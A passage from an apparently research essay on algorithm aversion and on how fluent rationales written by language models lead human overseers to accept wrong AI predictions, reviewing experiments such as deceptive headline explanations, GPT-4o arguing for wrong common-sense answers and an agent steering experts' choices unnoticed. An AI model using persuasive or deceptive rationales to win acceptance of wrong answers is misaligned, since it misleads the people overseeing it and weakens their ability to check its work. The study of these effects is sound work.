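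Professionals may be harder to influence. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security the same questions and advice as 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it came from an algorithm they ended up less accurate than the public. This is weak evidence that professionals would generally gain by listening to such advice, because the accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts. The advice was poor on one of these, giving a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack when sanctions did follow. Over the three questions, the advice had an average Brier score (a measure of squared error from 0, which is perfect, to 2) of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 from answering "50%" every time.

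The flu analyst resembles both groups in this experiment. She is a professional, which may make her discount the model. But she won't learn whether its forecast was right until January, so she has no recent error that would lower her trust in it.

### Where the balance lies

Two 2025 meta-analyses combined hundreds of comparisons between AI and humans. Both report people's preference as Cohen's d, a difference in standard deviations. Positive values here mean that people favour the AI.

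Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they favoured humans (d = −0.50). MIT's account of the work, *How we really judge AI* (2025), gives fraud detection as a typical case where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as cases where they resist it.

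Even the favourable conditions don't guarantee appreciation. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80% of similar studies under those conditions should find effects between −0.14 (mild aversion) and 0.67 (appreciation).

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 participants. They found a mild aversion on average (d = −0.21), which weakened from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, participants' judgments of the AI's competence showed no aversion (0.02), but their behaviour still did (−0.19). The newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so the trend covers little of the period in which people have used capable language models.

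People's attitudes to AI also depend on which humans it is compared with. In the data that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, people preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but were indifferent between AI and human non-experts (0.01). This may help explain why Logg and colleagues found that people favoured algorithmic advice, since most of their human advisers were ordinary participants.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the year of publication mattered but do not list it among the main influences. They did not test the effect of explanations. Zehnle and colleagues did, but the AI gave an explanation in only 13 of their 440 effect sizes. The average aversion was −0.22 with an explanation and −0.21 without. With so few cases, the true difference could be as large as about 0.24 in either direction, so the similar averages are poor evidence that explanations have no effect.

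A flu forecast is impersonal, so an analyst who thinks the model is good will probably favour it slightly over another person's forecast. She may still give it too little weight against her own opinion, as people tended to do in the data Berger and colleagues pooled. People can therefore continue to rely too little on algorithms even if they stop being averse to algorithms as such.

### Do explanations reduce aversion?

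Sunstein and Gaffe give five main reasons for algorithm aversion:

- People want to make their own choices.
- They have moral or emotional objections to being judged by an algorithm.
- They believe that human experts know things an algorithm doesn't.
- They don't know why algorithms perform well.
- They forgive human errors more easily.

An explanation most directly helps overseers who don't know why algorithms perform well. It might also show an overseer that the algorithm took into account something she thought only an expert would know. It doesn't satisfy her wish to decide for herself. That wish may be why letting people adjust a prediction works so well. Sunstein and Gaffe treat the overall effect of making algorithms interpretable as an open question.

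Not understanding an algorithm appears to put people off using it. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a recommender system predicted which jokes someone would find funny more accurately than strangers, friends or relatives did. Dina Gerdeman reports in *It's No Joke* (2020) that the study involved 75 pairs of people, many of them couples or close friends, and that the system was right 61% of the time and the humans 57%. People were still reluctant to rely on the system, partly because they believed they understood how a human chooses a joke better than how the system does.

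Yeomans and colleagues conclude that a recommender system must be both accurate and understood. But a feeling of understanding could be enough to increase its use. People can feel they understand a system without a correct account of how it works, so a false account that is easy to follow might increase use as much as a true one.

Other interventions work without giving people any information about the case in front of them. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was modest, at 0.23. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. They grouped the interventions by whether they targeted the person, the algorithm or the setting, so these averages do not isolate the effect of explanations.

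Two of the approaches they find most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither would help the flu analyst tell a right forecast from a wrong one. If she knew that forty other health authorities found the model useful, she would have the same reason to accept every forecast. This would lower her acceptance threshold, which counts as a success in a meta-analysis of aversion.

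Explanations can also reduce acceptance. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. Some explanations revealed that the AI marked down borrowers who were women or not white. People who saw this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. They had a moral reason to reject the predictions, which may well have been accurate.

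When participants' bonuses depended on borrowers repaying their loans, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since people could profit from a discriminatory prediction more comfortably if they didn't know the reasons for it. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

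A second experiment found that people undervalued explanations for reasons unrelated to conscience, even when the explanations would have complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, the process of working out in advance what one would do in each possible situation.

Suppose the flu analyst learns that a large hospital misreported its November admissions. The model's forecast is right 40% of the time if it relied on that hospital and 90% of the time if it didn't. Both cases are equally likely, and she can't tell which one applies. If she always accepts the forecast, she will be right 65% of the time. If an explanation listed the model's data sources, she could reject the forecast in the first case and accept it in the second, and she would be right 75% of the time. But she won't see that the list would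 raise her accuracy by ten percentage points unless she thinks through both cases before asking for it, and a list of data sources looks dull to someone who hasn't done so.

If overseers generally undervalue such information, developers who give them the explanations they ask for will provide too little of it.

### The case for persuasive rationales

Persuasion can improve people's decisions when they oversee an AI that predicts better than they do and they reject too many of its predictions. The 2015 experiments are the best evidence for this. Participants watched the model outperform them and became less willing to use it, so accurate information about its record was not enough to persuade them. They would have earned more if a well-written paragraph had kept them from abandoning the model.

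In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a person working with the AI is right about 73.5% of the time, compared with 77% for the AI alone, so there is room for improvement.

Suppose a rationale raised acceptance of right answers from 82% to 90%. By the break-even condition, the pair's accuracy would improve as long as acceptance of wrong answers rose by less than about 27 points. If the rationale only lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer, acceptance of wrong answers would rise by about 14 points, from 55% to 69%, and the pair's accuracy would increase by about three points.

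The argument therefore holds only if acceptance does not rise too much for wrong predictions. An AI that is right 77% of the time meets this condition easily, but its accuracy may vary between kinds of question. It might be right 90% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 51% on the rest. If people's acceptance rates are the same for both kinds, the rationale that adds three points to the overseer's accuracy overall adds about six on the easier questions and takes away about three on the harder ones, where the AI most needs checking.

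A rationale that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's answers can recover the accuracy they lose by overriding it, but it would add less than one percentage point to what the AI would achieve with no overseer. In the pooled data, accepting every answer would give 77% accuracy. If people kept the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and set the best possible threshold for accepting them, they and the AI together would be right about 77.9% of the time.

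## Why do well-written reasons convince people even when they are wrong?

Psychologists have identified several features that make a text more convincing without making it more likely to be true. The flu analyst's paragraph has all of them. It is easy to read, explains how an early peak would come about, includes details and technical terms, and sounds confident. Most of the experiments on these features predate language models, and some have held up much better than others.

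### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied it by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when the text was blue or red, which stood out, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. Since the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, the students seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth. The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation.

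The effect of legibility on belief may also be unreliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on a later version of the colour experiment. Participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. When Aktepe and Heck pooled these results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than earlier work had suggested.

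Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and there is much stronger evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, it estimates that people rate repeated statements about 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. Ease of processing may not be the only cause, because repetition also strengthens the links between ideas in memory.

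Rhyme, like good writing, can make a claim seem truer. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" was truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

A clear font is therefore unlikely to persuade the analyst to accept a bad forecast, but familiar claims might. If she has often read that early clusters mean a bad winter, the claim may seem true to her whether or not it applies this year.

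### Explaining an outcome

People think an outcome is more likely after they explain how it could happen. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, a 1977 study by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and then explained an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Even those who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical rated it as more likely than people who had not explained it did.

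Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed that people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. As they do, they look for information that bears on that outcome and neglect the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a rationale may be such a task, although the people in these studies came up with the explanations or scenarios themselves.

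Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested the effect of explanations that people only read. They gave 130 people five claims about real events, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Half the participants also read a short explanation of each claim. The explanation for the Black Death claim was that people stayed at home and avoided the infected, while the rich fled to the country. This describes how quarantines might have worked but gives no evidence that they ended the plague. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9% without an explanation and 70.0% with one.

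In a second experiment, with 52 people, a character in a dialogue made the claims. When the character also explained them, people were about 11 points more confident in the claims and rated the character about 13 points more reliable. Perceived reliability statistically accounted for around 90% of the effect on confidence. Some participants may simply have given similar answers to both questions, but a later experiment that directly varied the speaker's reliability confirmed that it affects belief. Explanations also made more difference when the speaker was unreliable, so less reliable advisers may gain the most from giving reasons.

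### Details and technical terms

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B).

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the sequence easier to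 imagine.

Critics have mostly attacked a different example, in which people say that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They object that some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That objection doesn't apply to the forecasters, because none of them saw both versions. The wording of the question does affect how many people commit the fallacy, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a health survey in percentages, 65% of people committed it, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description.

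The flu forecast is a separate claim from the reasons given for it, so real evidence for an early peak can properly raise its probability. But the analyst may mistake a coherent story for evidence. If the paragraph makes three independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

Technical terms can make an empty explanation seem better. Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. The bad explanations merely restated the finding. Adding an irrelevant remark about brain scans raised novices' average rating of the bad explanations from about −0.7 to +0.2, but barely changed their rating of the good ones. Students who had taken a neuroscience course reacted like novices, but the remark did not raise experts' ratings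 of the bad explanations.

Weisberg and colleagues found again in 2015, in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, that neuroscience jargon makes explanations more satisfying. Longer explanations also satisfied people more, whether or not they mentioned the brain. Robert Michael and colleagues tested whether pictures of brains make an argument more persuasive, and found almost no effect across ten experiments in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013). The findings being explained in Weisberg and colleagues' studies were all real, so the studies don't show that jargon makes people believe false predictions.

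### Confidence taken for competence

People often assume that a confident adviser knows more. Paul Price and Eric Stone called this the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004). They showed people two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that he knew more.

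Confidence can hurt credibility once people see a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge two witnesses who both turned out to be wrong about a minor detail. People then found the witness who had been unsure of that detail more credible than the one who had been certain.

The same heuristic may make language models more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet led quiz takers to a wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for people paid to mislead them. An analysis of the messages suggests that the model's more confident language may be part of the reason. The model's influence faded over repeated questions, as we would expect from the jury experiment.

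### What people infer from a model's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to those answers. These probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether an answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Across two sets of experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

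People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Their confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's calibration and the model's the "calibration gap". Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated it on these questions.

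That doesn't explain the second gap, which is in discrimination. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the standard explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. If the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the centers of the two curves are about 1 standard deviation apart for the models and 0.3 for people (a measure called d′). Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

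In the second set of experiments, each answer came with the words "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People's confidence closely followed the certainty expressed in the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, both from none to short and from short to long.

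Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. Longer explanations made both right and wrong answers look more convincing, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for accepting an answer.

### Rationales against common sense

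Most participants in that study knew little about the questions, so they had to rely on the text. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested questions about everyday life, which most people know well. It used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and paired each with its accepted answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one rationale for and one against each of the 200 answers. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both rationales. The researchers compared these 3,000 new ratings with earlier ones made without rationales.

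| Rationale shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Difference | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supporting rationales made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length for something obvious, people start to wonder whether it is obvious. Rationales against an answer changed ratings more than rationales for it, and lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a full point.

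People distinguished right answers from wrong ones best when they used only their own common sense, and all three kinds of rationale narrowed the difference in their ratings. However, the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed to the narrowing. For the social questions, the overall shift caused by supporting rationales was also not quite statistically significant.

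Rationale length had almost no effect in Palta and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues. But Steyvers and colleagues deliberately compared bare answers with explanations of around a hundred words, while Palta and colleagues only looked at natural variation among rationales written to the same instructions. People may also pay less attention to length when they can judge the answer for themselves.

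### When fluency is a fair cue

It can be reasonable to believe a well-written explanation. Reber and Unkelbach argue that processing fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. If 80% of the claims someone has met are true, a claim that feels easy because she has met it before has an 80% chance of being true, other things being equal. People can also unlearn the cue. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people first saw statements in which the easy-to-read ones were always false, and afterwards they tended to judge easy statements false.

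However, ease of reading is least useful as a sign of truth when people don't already know the answer. In *Truth feels easy*, a set of five experiments with 712 participants, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. When they didn't know whether statements were true, they found the true ones no easier to read than the false ones. Ease of reading may therefore reflect what the reader already believes.

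The details in an explanation are a better cue to how much the writer knows, at least when a person wrote it. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people described pictures on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, then took a quiz on each subject. People who scored above 90% gave about three times as many specific facts per description as those who scored below 50%. Their descriptions were not noticeably longer, so length was a poor cue even among humans.

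Another 160 people read descriptions by two of the writers and guessed which had scored higher on the quiz. They were right 65% of the time after one description from each writer and 74% after twelve. Bower and colleagues estimate that even someone who had seen half of the writers' quiz results would have been right only 79% of the time.

False details persuaded the readers who knew least. In the study's fitted model, each additional true fact raised the odds that a reader would choose the writer who stated it by about 38%. Each false fact raised those odds by about 15% among readers who scored 50% on the quiz, but did not raise them among readers who scored 90%. This did little harm to the less knowledgeable readers because only 14% of the specific statements were false, and the writers had no reason to bluff.

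In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people produce arguments lazily but evaluate other people's arguments with care. An experiment in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, supports this claim. People solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument, and they did so more often when it supported a wrong answer.

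People also judge arguments more carefully when they have something at stake. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments for a new exam. Nine weak arguments were more persuasive than three when the exam would affect only later students, but not when the participants might have to take it themselves.

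An overseer with a serious decision to make should therefore do better than a bored participant in an online study, but they also need a way to check the reasoning. The participants in Trouche's experiment could find the flaw by working through the problem again. The flu analyst can't check a claim about vaccination rates unless she has the figures, so she has to judge it by how much the writer seems to know.

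### Whether the cue holds for language models

How much a fluent rationale should change the overseer's mind depends on how often right and wrong predictions come with one:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent, if right) / P(fluent, if wrong).

Suppose a human adviser is right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. He writes fluently in 80% of the cases where he is right and 40% of those where he is wrong, so a fluent paragraph from him raises the odds that he is right to 6 to 1, or 86%. A language model is also right 75% of the time but always writes fluently, so its fluency leaves the odds at 3 to 1. An analyst who reads the model's paragraphs as she would the adviser's will believe that its forecasts have an 86% chance of being right when the true figure is 75%. If accepting a wrong forecast is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, she should accept only forecasts with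 a better than 80% chance of being right. Because she believes the figure is 86%, she would accept all of the model's forecasts when she should accept none.

People seem to judge language models as they judge each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about what a model can do. If a friend is fussy about grammar, people expect the friend to be good at constructing sentences too, and they generalise about language models in a similar way.

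The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that the ratio in the formula can be close to 1. The model produced a rationale for every wrong answer that Palta and colleagues gave it, and these rationales made the wrong answers seem more plausible. GPT-4o wrote them on request, but something similar may happen when a model explains its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has given an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the model's internal confidence was low. They also suspect that training contributes to this by rewarding explanations people like.

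A model could still provide a useful cue by declining to answer when it would probably be wrong. Suppose a bold model and a cautious one each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 50, the bold model gives 30 wrong answers and the cautious one gives two, and they decline the rest. The bold model is then right in 50 of the 80 answers it gives, or about 63%, and the cautious model in 50 of 52, or 96%. An answer from the cautious model is therefore much more likely to be right, simply because that model chose to answer.

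An overseer can't tell from a single well-written paragraph which kind of model wrote it. She would need to know how often the model guesses on questions like hers. A guess might also read differently from an answer the model knows, but the evidence on this from Steyvers and colleagues comes from much older models.

The wording of an explanation can help people judge an answer if it reflects the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second set of experiments using only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model was unsure. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, than people who had read the standard explanations.

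However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one among the other three. The flu analyst has only two options, so an honest "I am not sure" would help her whenever it meant that the forecast was more likely to be wrong than right.

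## Do AI-written rationales lead people to accept more wrong predictions?

The most direct test is to show people the same AI predictions with and without a rationale and count how many wrong ones they accept. Researchers ran such experiments for years before language models could write the rationales. The explanation then was usually a set of highlighted words or a list of the factors that counted most in the prediction.

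### Explanations before language models

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test. People received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

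The AI's accuracy mattered to the design because, with a much more accurate AI, even an empty explanation could have looked helpful just by getting people to agree with the AI more often.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) drew a similar conclusion from several other experiments. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations made worse decisions on average than they would have with no AI. The proposed reason is that people mostly decide by quick rules of thumb and don't work through the explanation.

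Some kinds of explanation may lead people to accept more wrong recommendations than others. In the pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, people followed 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features mattered, and 70.9% when they saw the outcome the AI predicted. Individuals varied a lot, so the increase to 70.9% is only suggestive.

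In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI, but no better than people who saw only the predictions. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on humans working with AI. On average, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and explanations from the AI made no detectable difference.

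Rationales can lead people to accept more right predictions and more wrong ones with no average effect on accuracy, so several of the newer experiments report the two acceptance rates separately.

### Hard factual questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test with rationales from a language model. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Theta was right on four of the eight. It gave its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

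The researchers had ChatGPT write two one-paragraph explanations for every question, one for why the right answer was correct and one for why the wrong answer was correct. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. Accuracy, d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from these rates.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | People's accuracy |
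|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This result comes from the choice of questions. The researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. Kim and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to subjects people know more about.

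Explanations raised acceptance of Theta's right answers by 11 points and of its wrong answers by 4.6. On its own, the second increase could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues base their case for it on a statistical model of all the answers together. In that model, explanations increased agreement, and there was no evidence that the increase depended on whether Theta was right.

The participants' ratings support that reading. When they saw explanations, they rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost equally on a seven-point scale (5.52 and 5.51), so the explanations didn't help them tell which answers to doubt. When people saw only sources, they rated the justification lower for wrong answers (3.90) than for right ones (4.45).

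Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points while raising acceptance of right ones. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people ended up right 37.0% of the time if they clicked a source, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they kept the wrong answer in most cases. The links in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate, which users of other systems can't take for granted.

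Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Most people therefore accepted the answer even when the explanation gave them enough information to reject it. The contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference in acceptance rates.

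### More persuasive wording

Kim and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations, so they could not tell whether better rhetoric would have convinced more people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied the rhetoric and kept the predictions the same.

In this study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about each case along with GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the wording of the request. A quarter saw no explanation for the prediction. The others saw one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 decisions, people learned whether they had been right.

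Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Neither prediction held up well. Reliance differed between the groups, but only people given neutral explanations clearly relied on the AI more than people shown just its prediction. Somewhat persuasive explanations came close to producing a clear increase, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people noticed their exaggerated and manipulative language. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

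Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. By the break-even condition, if people rely more on an AI that is right about 70% of the time and their accuracy doesn't rise, their acceptance rate for wrong predictions must have risen about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as their rate for right ones. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split the data by whether the AI was right. People who saw only the prediction distinguished right predictions from wrong ones fairly well, and explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong.

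This analysis was unplanned, and the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy. With 80 people making 20 decisions each, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups by about three percentage points in either direction. If an explanation made people five points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by only two points.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 589 people judge news headlines with help from an AI that sometimes called a false headline true or a true one false. These wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines, and doubt about true ones, more when the AI added an explanation written to deceive than when it gave no explanation.

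Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. This may be partly because honest explanations often confirm what readers already think, so readers have less room to change their minds. Explanations with invalid logic were less credible and did less harm.

A model that argues for a falsehood on request differs from one that makes a mistake and then justifies it, but the two texts may look much alike to a reader. These three experiments suggest that plain, coherent prose is enough to get people to accept a wrong answer, and that visible flaws or heavy salesmanship make people less likely to accept it. Current language models usually write plain, coherent explanations even when no one asks them to be persuasive.

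### Decisions without a clear right answer

Most participants in these experiments were new to the task, but Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues worked with people who screen real proposals. In their experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries should go on to the next round of a global health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Sometimes they worked alone, sometimes they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and sometimes they also saw a written rationale for the recommendation.

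*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, separated objective reasons for failing an entry from subjective ones. When GPT-4 recommended a fail on subjective grounds, screeners who had its rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than screeners who didn't. This held for both experts and community screeners. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on objective grounds.

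A screener can check an objective claim against the application. There is much less to check a subjective claim against, such as the claim that an idea isn't original enough, so the screener may be persuaded by how well it is argued. Mouse-tracking data fit this idea. Screeners who clicked more on objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to overrule GPT-4, especially when they had its rationale. But a screener who already disagrees has more reason to click, so the clicking may not have caused the overruling.

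*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,002 screening decisions and their quality. Screeners who had AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, made better decisions than screeners working alone. Adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions any further, and it may have led them to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

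A more recent version of the analysis is less favourable to the rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions and that rationales did not. Screeners with rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and they less often overruled the AI when they should have. The researchers attribute this to people reading the text instead of checking the entry themselves.

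The researchers counted a rejection as wrong if an independent panel of experts thought the entry should have advanced. This is a weaker standard than the correct answer in a quiz, because such panels can be mistaken about early-stage ideas. The lopsided effect is still a concern for any organisation that uses AI to screen applications, because it will eventually find out about the bad ideas it accepts but not the good ones it rejects.

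Boussioux gives a more positive account of the experts in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* They examined the AI's suggestions more critically than other screeners did and seemed to look for proof. They still agreed with the AI most of the time, and the closer reading used up the time it was supposed to save.

Experts can also follow an argument without noticing how much it has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help analyse data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for one chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's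 arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

No option was wrong in that experiment, so following the agent was not an error. Every group that learned the agent's preference also heard its arguments, so the 86% may be due more to the recommendation than to the reasons.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

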